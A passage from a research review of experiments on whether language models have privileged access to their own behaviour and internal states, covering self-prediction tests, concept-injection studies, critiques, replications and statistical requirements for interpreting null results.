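The behaviour drifted anyway, and the trained model's answers matched the original's about 80% of the time. The researchers scored the trained model's explanations against its current behaviour and against the original model's behaviour, on which the labels were based. The explanations fitted the current behaviour better. On questions where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time. The figure was 82% on a task about judging people in Reddit posts and 63% on one about refusing requests. When λ was zero, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better.

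This design compares how well one reporter's explanations fit two sets of behaviour, but showing a self-advantage requires comparing two reporters on the same behaviour. Guo and colleagues ran that comparison as a check, training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the drifted model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the drifted model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. The copy was nearly the same model, and it had training labels for the drifted model's current behaviour, which the drifted model lacked. Unlike the feature-description results, this result is hard to attribute to similarity alone.

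The observer's explanations, however, also followed its own behaviour more closely than the behaviour it was supposed to describe. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's behaviour in only 53% of cases, yet Qwen's explanations still described Qwen best. Part of a model's lead over an observer in a cross-model test may therefore come from the observer describing its own behaviour.

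A further experiment used nonsense questions, for which general knowledge is useless. The researchers trained a model on arbitrary answers to some of them, without explanations, while also training it to explain its answers to ordinary exam questions. The model then explained its answers to the trained nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. An outsider with the same answer records might have done as well, but the model's explanations were also correct 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen, for which no record of its answers existed.

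Guo and colleagues also found that swapping activations between prompts shifted the model's answers and its explanations together. The correlation was .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty. Both findings fit the self-simulation hypothesis of Binder and colleagues.

### What separates the null result from the positive ones

The most promising explanation for the differing results is the kind of fact being predicted. In the hint experiments of Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, the answer is a single letter, which a model can compute in one pass but an outsider has to guess. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the behaviour is usually a property of a long reply that the outsider can read, so there is less for the model to simulate and the outsider is missing less information. Llama's scores on hint removal fit this explanation. Its lead over Qwen was 7.1 points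 when the explanation had to include the new answer, but only 2.9 when the question was just whether the answer would change, which is closer to what Karvonen and colleagues asked. But Qwen's lead on that narrower question was still 16.5 points.

Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage with hints when they compared GPT-4o and Llama 70B. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to flip their answers to maths, coding, safety and fairness prompts. Qwen explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but they did find an own-model advantage between Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that general ability matters at least as much as being the same model. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models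 are better at writing edits that flip their own answers. This could reflect the same general ability, since they did not compare the models with an outside observer.

Similarity between the models cannot explain why Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues disagree, because both compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. But similarity limits what we can conclude from some of the positive results. The feature descriptions show an advantage over models from other families but none over models from the same family. Mayne and colleagues compared explanations only across families, so nobody knows whether Claude Sonnet's explanations would predict Claude Opus as well as Opus's own do. If they would, the small advantage would be shared by the whole family.

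A hidden reasoning trace would be an obvious source of private information for a model, but the Gemma 3 models showed a self-advantage without one. When Mayne and colleagues switched reasoning off in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the self-advantages were 3.4 and 8.9 points, not systematically smaller than with reasoning on. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their models without reasoning, but given these results, the lack of reasoning cannot account for their null result.

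Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their models may have needed more training, because a model must learn how the target generally behaves before it can gain from private information. The general pattern is simple with hints, so about 12,600 examples were enough for Li and colleagues, but nearly 24,000 may be too few when each one concerns a different quirk. The results on feature descriptions don't support this idea, since the self-advantage there was largest when training data was scarce. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score at describing its own features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score at describing Llama's. Describing a feature is a different task, though, and neither study varied the amount of training on prompt edits.

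Drift in the model's behaviour during training is another possible explanation, since the explanations in Guo and colleagues' study matched the model's current behaviour only when a penalty kept that behaviour close to the original. Karvonen and colleagues did not use such a penalty in their main runs. A separate run with one kept Qwen's behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions, though they did not train a cross-model predictor in the same way. Li and colleagues also found a self-advantage without a penalty, so drift is at most part of the explanation.

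Karvonen and colleagues' null result is consistent with Mayne and colleagues' findings if the true advantage is as small as the one they measured. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors for each model, enough to detect a lead of about one correct prediction per hundred, which Karvonen and colleagues' test could not have detected. The null result does conflict with Li and colleagues' finding, because a lead of 16.5 points in predicting whether the answer would change would have been obvious in that test.

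The most useful next experiment would compare the same two models on the hint task, then change one feature of the task at a time. Karvonen and colleagues tested their self-trained Qwen on hint questions but report no cross-trained model for comparison. Adding one would show whether the self-trained model's advantage returns on this task. If it does, researchers could show the cross-trained model the target's answer, or ask for a paragraph instead of a letter, and see which change removes the advantage.

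## Reports about internal states: input-only classifiers and injected concepts

Most of the tests so far scored a model's reports against its behavior, such as the answer it gives or how often it abandons that answer. Other tests check reports against the model's internal activations. Researchers either ask the model to predict a label computed from its activations, or change the activations and ask whether it notices. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues re-examined prominent studies of both kinds and concluded that neither kind shows that models monitor their own states.

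### Predicting labels computed from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed their design from biofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of a bodily signal and learn to control it. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on short first-person statements, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and trained a probe on its activations to recognise ethical violations. They then split the statements into two groups by the probe's score. In a fresh conversation, they gave Llama up to several hundred statements labelled by group and asked it to predict the label of a new one. It did considerably better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that the model can monitor its activations.

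But the labels also follow a pattern in the text. The probe separates statements about wrongdoing from the rest, so anyone who reads the labelled examples can work out the rule and apply it to the next statement. Lindsey raised the same objection.

Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations. The probe's scores still measured the model's internal state, but they no longer corresponded to anything a reader would recognise. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

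Ji-An and colleagues also labeled statements without a trained probe, by splitting them according to the directions in which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any processing. The classifiers had no information about how Llama processed a statement, yet they predicted the labels as well as Llama did or better.

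The classifier result shows that success on this task need not involve privileged self-access. The shuffling result is harder to interpret. A model might be able to read its activations in general and still fail to find an arbitrary direction from a few hundred examples, especially since each activation contains more numbers than there were examples. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with enough examples on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that accepts much longer prompts, and accuracy dropped again. Even so, a model may have no ready-made way to report a meaningless direction, and when the direction is meaningful, the label can be inferred from the text. The design therefore has trouble detecting privileged access even if it exists.

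#### Which belief wins

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models about conflicts between what they have learned and claims in a prompt. In one case, they told a model that George Auriol worked in London and then asked where he worked, although it had learned that he worked in Paris. To measure how strongly the activations represent each answer, they copied an activation over the x in an unrelated prompt, "Sure, I will tell you about x", and checked whether the model went on to mention Paris or London. They averaged the results over layers and generated tokens to get a "belief dominance" score for each answer. They divided the scores into three bands, showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the band for new cases.

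Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the input embeddings of two names per question. In a question about the capital of France, these might be "France" and the false answer "Rome". The classifiers' input therefore included nothing to indicate that the prompt contained a false claim. The table gives the accuracy of each predictor.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, correct answer's score | Llama 3 70B, false answer's score | Gemma 3 27B, correct answer's score | Gemma 3 27B, false answer's score |
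|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, from 30 examples | .46 | .54 | .48 | .42 |
| Classifier on the question's subject and the false answer | .50 | .55 | .57 | .50 |
| Classifier on the correct and false answers | .49 | .57 | .55 | .48 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about familiar names better and are harder to persuade that those facts are wrong.

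The comparison favours the classifiers in one respect, because they trained on 450 cases and the models saw only 30. A model given 450 examples might have outperformed them. But the models had little success to explain. Always choosing the most common band would have scored .42 for the correct answer and .57 for the false one, though the models could not have learned from their balanced examples which band that was.

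As further evidence, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reported that when they added to the model's activations a pattern representing the false answer, the model predicted a higher score for that answer and a lower one for the correct answer. Singh and colleagues reply that the names alone partly determine the scores. Changing how the model represents a name could therefore change its prediction without the model drawing on its beliefs.

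### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, avoided the problem of clues in the text by changing a model's activations but not its prompt. His main experiment has four steps.

1. Ask Claude to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
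3. On some trials, add the pattern to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if Claude reports an injected thought and identifies it, and reports it before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. It did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Claude Opus 4 performed about as well, and other Claude models did worse. Models not yet trained to be assistants showed no net success, because they often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected.

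Injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also considered whether Claude reports a thought only because that gives it a chance to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. He therefore changed the prompt so that Claude could name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Claude still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

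#### Why the text cannot give the answer away

This design establishes privileged access, at least relative to an observer who sees only the text. The prompt is the same on injection and control trials, so with 100 trials of each kind, such an observer would be right half the time on average, whatever their strategy. Claude, with 20 correct detections and no false alarms, would be right on 120 of the 200 trials, or 60%. The prompt contains nothing a second model could use to tell the trials apart, so no comparison with one is needed.

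Claude's own reply could reveal the injected concept. Injection makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, and a model that notices it is writing about bread could infer the injection, as could anyone reading the reply. Lindsey therefore requires the model to detect the injection before the concept appears in its reply. Someone who can read the activations could also detect the injection, so whether Claude's access is privileged relative to that observer depends on the same question about special knowledge that arose with the cost-relative definition.

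#### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
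- Internality: the influence of the state on the description does not pass through the model's own output. A model that concludes from its strange earlier replies that someone has manipulated it fails this test.
- Metacognitive representation: the description comes from an internal state that represents the first one, and not just from an impulse to say a particular word.

The experiment tests the first three fairly directly. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the last. An impulse to say "bread" would not by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought, so the model must have registered in some way that something was there. He acknowledges that he did not show the metacognitive representation itself.

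Two other experiments support the idea that Claude consults its earlier activations. In one, he injected a word's pattern while Claude read an unrelated sentence. Claude could often repeat the sentence and also name the word it was "thinking" about, so the injection had not just made it misread the text. In the other, he asked Claude what word a sentence brought to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked about it, Claude usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by checking what it was representing beforehand.

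### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, but they argue that introspection also requires what they call second-order computation. This condition is close to Lindsey's metacognitive criterion and requires an internal representation with content such as "my normal state was altered". Using internal states is not enough, because a language model uses them in everything it does. For example, a model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, but this is not considered introspection.

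They compare this to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The accuracy of a report does not show which kind of system produced it. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a state, treating its list of numbers as an arrow, exceeds 110. If a state normally has a length of about 100, and the injected pattern has a length of 60 and points in an unrelated direction, the altered state has a length of √(100² + 60²), or about 117. The rule then catches every such injection and raises no false alarms. Its reports are accurate and grounded, but nothing in it represents the state as a state.

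The example shows that Lindsey's argument from the yes-or-no question is not decisive, since the rule also turns a state into a "yes" without merely repeating its content. Singh and colleagues suggest further evidence to look for. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to express more caution. It should also do more than track simple cues, so a supposed detector of interventions should not respond when a state is unusually large for some ordinary reason.

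#### The gaslight trials

In Lindsey's design, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detects only that something is odd would score as well as one that detects the intervention. Singh and colleagues separated the two with "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations unchanged and added sentences to the prompt such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by a concept.

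They first gave models the choice between "injected thought" and "nothing". Gemma 3 27B chose "injected thought" on 10.9% of injection trials, 48.5% of gaslight trials and no control trials. Llama 3.1 8B chose it on 35.8% of injection trials, 32.9% of gaslight trials and 19.6% of control trials.

They then told the models about all three kinds of trial and asked which kind each one was. The table shows the percentage of trials on which Llama 3.1 70B gave each answer, with one of the two prompts.

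| What the researchers did | Answer: nothing | Answer: injected thought | Answer: manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

When Llama detected an injection, it attributed the anomaly to the prompt about as often as to its activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a general signal that something is wrong.

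The results support a more limited conclusion. Llama reported an injected thought more than twice as often on injection trials as on gaslight trials, so its answers partly distinguished the two. It also answered "nothing" on 55% of gaslight trials, which a general detector of oddity should not do. Only gaslight trials contain sentences about an obsession, so they are easy to identify by reading. A model that labels 27.7% of them correctly is failing at reading or at following the instructions, so its confusion between the categories is weak evidence about whether it can detect its own internal states.

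The layer at which a concept is injected may matter too. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and strength that made each model's answers most accurate, and in the main experiment the best layer for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. A pattern injected that early passes through nearly the whole network, much as a word in the prompt would, so the model might well fail to distinguish it from text. Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through a much more capable model. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

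### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether models that detect an injected concept can also identify it. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection on 53.9% of the trials with intelligible replies, and Llama on 31.7%. Neither model raised a false alarm, though Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, with best rates of 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

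The wrong answers had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen said "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 cases where it named a specific wrong concept. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", the guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had some idea of the content, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "ocean" for "river".

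Further experiments changed identification much more than detection:

- The researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word itself. For Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the reply began. Detection barely changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
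- They measured when Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words at layer 35.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model first notices something unusual and then guesses the concept. It guesses correctly mainly when continued injection pushes it to talk about that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an account of what it was. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, a model has privileged access to roughly one bit of information, namely whether an injection occurred. Lindsey's 20% would then overstate what Claude knows about the content of its state, but not its ability to notice a change. Lindsey allows for this, writing that once a model has noticed an injection,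 it is unsurprising that it goes on to talk about the concept.

#### How far to trust the detections

Injected models also make false claims. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether it could tell that another model had received an injection, which it had no way of knowing. At many layers, an injected Qwen said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At the layer and strength where the contrast was clearest, it still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims. The zero false-alarm rate therefore applies only to models without an injection. An injected model is more likely to accept several kinds of strange suggestion, so its reports of injected thoughts are evidence of detection only to the extent that they exceed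 this tendency.

They had originally argued that Qwen had direct access to its own state because detection rates were higher for questions about Qwen than for questions about another model. They lost confidence in this argument when they found that the prompt about the other model was longer. A long prompt about Qwen produced similarly low detection rates. Some of the gap remained when the prompt about another model was short.

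*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that current open models meet neither Lindsey's internality criterion nor his metacognitive one. It tests whether injection also pushes models towards "yes" on factual questions unrelated to the concept. Lindsey found no such effect in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald found the effect on only a few of 20 questions, and on questions the models normally answer "no", injection usually lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no" inside the network. A general bias towards "yes" therefore does not explain their results, though a bias specific to questions about strange experiences explains part of them.

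#### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

Another attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result used Llama 3.1 405B and had no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. At low injection strengths, Llama wrote coherently but did not mention the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. The experimenter suggested that the ability Lindsey reported might come from something in Anthropic's training.

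The failed attempt may differ from Lederman and Mahowald's result on the same model because of the choice of layer. It injected its patterns at layers 70 to 100 of 126, following Lindsey's finding about Claude. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama detected 31.7% of injections at layer 30 but only 4.3% at layer 70. The failed attempt also used two concepts and a compressed copy of the model, and it required the model to identify the concept as well as detect it. It shows that the best layer for Claude does not carry over to Llama, but not that Llama cannot detect injected concepts.

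### Looking for the mechanism

Some models may detect injected concepts without reporting them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection in its replies, but its activations carried a clear signal of one, which weakened only in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI systems, sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar signal inside their models on trials where the models denied an injection.

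Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also recovered up to 1.36 bits of information about which of nine equally likely concepts had been injected, 43% of the maximum of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. This seems to contradict the idea that models notice only that something happened. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection leaves traces that make the concept more probable, whether or not the model recognises them as traces of an injection. Both results could hold if the content is present in the activations but the process that detects injections does not use it.

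*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, investigated how open models detect injected concepts. Detection held up across varied prompts with no false positives, and models acquired it in post-training. It did not reduce to a single direction in the activations that favours "yes". This makes the simplest deflationary explanations less likely, but it is compatible with the view of Singh and colleagues, who think the models have an anomaly detector. Lindsey had proposed such a detector as one possible mechanism, and noted that it must have developed for some other purpose, since no model encounters injected concepts in training.

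It is therefore unclear whether a mechanism that detects injections would help a model report its ordinary states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied this by fine-tuning small models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B, to report internal values that could be measured exactly, such as how active a particular neuron is at a particular word. On ordinary text, the reports correlated highly with the true values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one, many reports did not change to match. The models had learned to estimate the value from the surrounding text and other activations instead of from the neuron itself, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

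The two scores correspond to the two designs in earlier experiments. Ji-An and colleagues and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues mostly tested states that arise naturally, which a model can predict from the text. Lindsey tested states he had altered, which a model can detect by noticing an anomaly. Tang and colleagues accept a report as faithful only if it scores well on both.

Tang and colleagues replaced a neuron's value during training and rewarded models for reporting the new value, which the models learned to do. The text gives no clue to a random replacement, so a model that reports it correctly has information that the text doesn't contain. The skill carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers outside the training data. The components that passed on natural values overlapped only partly with those that passed on replaced ones, so success at detecting injections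 may be a poor guide to how well a model reports its ordinary states. Tang and colleagues do not claim that their models have metacognitive representations. The models translate an internal value directly into a number, as a probe would.

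## Why some tests find a self-advantage and others do not

The table lists the main tests, with the features most likely to explain why their results differ.

| Fact tested | Study | Trained for the task | Outside observer | Similarity controlled | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of own short answers | Binder and colleagues | Yes | Another model with the same training records | No | 13 to 17 points (0.8 for GPT-3.5) |
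| Properties of own long answers | Binder and colleagues | Yes | Guessing the most common answer | Not applicable | None |
| Own word choices and ethical choices | Naphade and colleagues | No | Other models, without records | No | Yes, on average |
| Grammar and word prediction | Song and colleagues | No | 20 other models | Yes | None |
| Sampling temperature | Song and colleagues | No | Other models reading the text | No | None, with every reader at chance |
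| Own correctness, stated | Moran and Whiting | No | 19 other models | Partly, by accuracy | None, except on MATH |
| Own correctness, predicted | Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Another model with the same records | No | None, or very small |
| Own correctness, in activations | Ashuach and colleagues | Probes only | Probes on other models' activations | No | Small for facts, none for mathematics |
| Conduct in nine evaluations | Blandfort and Pawar | Mostly not | Other models' answers and behaviour | Partly, by the other models' average | None (+0.02) |
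| Effect of a prompt edit | *Would this change your answer?* | Yes | Another model with the same records | No | None |
| Chance that an edit flips an answer | Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Another trained model | No | In one pair of models, not in another |
| Own answer without a hint | Li and colleagues | Yes | Another model with the same records | No | 7 to 25 points |
| Meaning of own features | Li and colleagues | Yes | Close relatives and other families | Yes | None over close relatives |
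| Own answer without a hint, after drift | Guo and colleagues | Yes | A fresh copy of the original model | Largely | About 10 points |
| Reasons for own answers | Mayne and colleagues | No | Models of other families | No | 2 to 4 points |
| Labels computed from activations | Singh and colleagues | No | Classifiers that see only the input | Not applicable | None |
| Injected concepts | Lindsey | No | Any reader of the text | Not applicable | 20% detected, no false alarms |

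No single column of the table separates the positive results from the null ones. Both groups include trained and untrained models, as well as strong and weak observers.

### Facts that one pass settles

A model may have private information only about facts that a single pass through its network computes. This explanation fits nearly every result for the trained models. It accounts for the gap between short and long answers in Binder and colleagues' study. It also explains why Li and colleagues found a large self-advantage on hints while *Would this change your answer?* found none on prompt edits.

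Song and colleagues found no self-advantage in word prediction, even on nonsense sentences. This should be the easiest case, because a model's preference between two next words is the direct output of one forward pass. The models may have had no advantage because they answer in a different pass, where the sentence fragment appears inside a question and they have to work out what they would write if they saw the fragment alone. Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at such hypothetical questions before training. Fitting into one pass may therefore be necessary for a model to have an advantage on a fact, but it is not sufficient.

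Preferences are a harder case. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had random hidden weights on five attributes, so one might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training examples contained only choices, with no reports of preferences. In new conversations, the researchers asked the 32-billion-parameter model how much each character cared about each attribute. The correlation between its reports and the preferences its choices revealed rose from .25 early in training to .83 later.

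This result casts doubt on Blandfort and Pawar's idea that models cannot report their conduct because a tendency across many situations appears in no single pass. The characters' preferences also span many situations, but the model has to use the weight on noise every time it compares two washing machines, so a single pass may well represent it. No pass has to compute how often the model gives in to pushback about astronomy. Whether a model can report a fact about itself may therefore depend on whether some pass has to compute that fact, rather than on how many situations it covers.

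The experiment doesn't show a self-advantage, because Atkinson and colleagues worked out the model's preferences from its choices by regression, and an observer with the same choices could do the same. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Plunkett and colleagues with the same design, in which untrained models' reports were uncorrelated with the trained models' weights (.10 and −.01). That result rules out common sense as the source of the trained models' reports, but it doesn't rule out that an observer with their choices could do as well.

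### Training to report

Binder and colleagues' models barely matched a simple baseline until they were trained on records of their own behavior. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents that study and Song and colleagues' grammar study as conflicting evidence on privileged access. But Song and colleagues did no training, so their result agrees with what Binder and colleagues found before training.

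Other trained models, including those in *Would this change your answer?* and in Xiao and colleagues' study, gained little or no lead over the observer. Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning did not consistently improve results on sycophancy. Training on a model's records also helps the observer, because both predictors learn from the same evidence. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models to answer questions about their own behaviour. All three improved, but they showed no general own-model advantage.

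Training isn't necessary for a self-advantage either. Lindsey did not train Claude to detect injected concepts, and Mayne et al. found an advantage in untrained models from all five families. That advantage was about one extra correct prediction per hundred, though, while the trained models in Binder et al., Li et al. and Guo et al. mostly led by 7 to 25 points.

The kind of training may also affect what a model learns. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, a second round of fine-tuning on accurate self-reports improved two models' reports of preferences that nobody had trained into them, in areas outside the training data. The correlations rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. By contrast, the gains in Blandfort and Pawar's study did not extend far beyond the training material.

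### Differences between models

A model can have a self-advantage only on facts that vary between models. This explains the tie on exam accuracy in Blandfort and Pawar's study. It also explains why Ashuach and colleagues found a consistent signal for factual recall only on questions where the models disagreed.

A test that leaves room for a self-advantage may still not find one. Models differed widely on DiscrimEval, and Song and colleagues' nonsense sentences had no right answer for models to share, but neither test found an advantage.

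Differences between models can also give the target a misleading lead, because an observer that resembles the target less will often predict it less well. This depends on how the observer makes its predictions. An observer predicting a letter or a country name may give its own answer, as Guo and colleagues' observers tended to do. Its own habits matter less when it judges whether a question is hard or reads a reply the target has already written. That would help explain why Qwen and Llama showed a large lead on hints but none on prompt edits.

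Similarity probably does not explain every self-advantage. Guo and colleagues used an observer that was nearly the same model as the target, so their result is the strongest evidence in the table for a self-advantage in ordinary behaviour.

### The strength of the observer

Some tests may find a self-advantage because the outside observer is weak. In the studies by Naphade and colleagues and by Mayne and colleagues, for example, the outside models had no records of the target model. A strong observer can erase the advantage or reverse it, as when Qwen was better at judging Llama's answers than Llama was.

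A crossed design separates general ability from self-knowledge. Suppose that a predictor's score is the sum of its own ability, how easy the target is to predict, and a bonus b if predictor and target are the same model. With two models, A and B:

(A predicting A − B predicting A) + (B predicting B − A predicting B) = 2b

Ability and ease cancel, because each model appears once with a plus and once with a minus in each role. Half the sum is the average self-advantage. Applied to published scores, this gives:

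| Fact | Models | Lead on one target | Lead on the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of a short answer (accuracy) | Llama 70B, GPT-4o | 16.7 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| Answer without a hint (exact match) | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 7.1 | 16.2 |
| Whether removing the hint changes the answer (F1) | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Own correctness, from the question (AUC × 100) | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | 3.1 | −0.6 | 1.3 |

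In the first three rows, each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so weak observers can't explain those results. Xiao and colleagues' correctness result shrinks to almost nothing. Similarity raises both leads, and the formula doesn't remove that effect, so a positive average still needs a control such as Guo and colleagues' copy.

### Size and date of the model

Lindsey found that the most capable Claude models detected injected concepts best. Size also mattered when Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of the models learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest began to report those preferences accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gave reports that correlated negatively with their own choices.

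The smaller, 14-billion-parameter model's reports became markedly more accurate, however, when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to use. If so, the model already had the mechanisms for reporting its preferences, but ordinary training stored the preferences in layers too late for those mechanisms to use.

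Larger models are not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the predictions of frontier models that saw the exact items had a correlation of +0.36 with their behaviour, against +0.32 for smaller models. Zeng and colleagues scored 18 models by how much their predictions improved on a simple guess based on each model's overall behaviour, and the ranking did not follow general capability. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, though both had predicted that their answer would not change.

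The conduct study probably tested the newest models in the table, and a flat result up to that point doesn't settle what later models can do.

### What a null result needs

Two reviews from late 2026 reach similar conclusions about the mixed evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, concludes that any such capacity is narrow, unreliable and dependent on the experimental setup. Neither review considers how likely each failed test was to detect an advantage. A null result is evidence against an advantage only if the test would probably have detected one that existed. This requires four things.

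A test can find a self-advantage only if the models differ on the fact being tested and the difference is stable enough to measure. A noise ceiling and an estimate of the model-specific share show how large an advantage the test could have found.

Researchers should run a positive control to show that the same procedure finds an advantage where one is known to exist. A test at a single setting can mislead. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a 32-billion-parameter model's activations on one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. It was right 37.7% of the time when they made the change at layer 6 and 89.6% at layer 0, with chance at 11.1%. An experimenter who tried only layer 6 would have badly underestimated the model's ability to locate the change.

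A probe can provide part of the control by showing that the information is present. Early in the same model's training, Rubin and colleagues' probe located the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. The probe also beat chance, at 37.2%, in a network with random weights, so a probe's success does not show that a model has learned to use the information.

**A stated interval.** The test has to be precise enough to exclude an advantage of a size that matters. Suppose that two predictors are each right about 75% of the time and their errors are independent. The 95% margin on the difference between them is

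1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of questions. To bring the margin down to one point, about the size of Mayne and colleagues' effect, n must be about 14,400. If the predictors are right or wrong together on 80% of questions, about 7,700 will do. *Would this change your answer?* used about 1,400 to 1,500 claims per target.

A fair test needs a question the model can understand and an answer format that lets it express what it knows. Van Duijn and colleagues compare a model tested without these to a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because the wording confuses her. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also allows that some failures of self-report reflect current training and prompting rather than a fundamental limit.

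### Which null results meet these requirements

The temperature result, in which every reader performed at chance, meets none of these conditions. The grammar study left very little room for an advantage between nearly identical models, it had no positive control, and most of its prompts did not ask about the model.

Aoki and colleagues asked four open models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. The models did not know what the score measured, and the text contained no information about it because the sentence never changed. The feedback had small and inconsistent effects. The task tests whether models can control their internal states rather than report them, and its null result is hard to interpret because the researchers did not show that any system could learn the rule from 50 scores.

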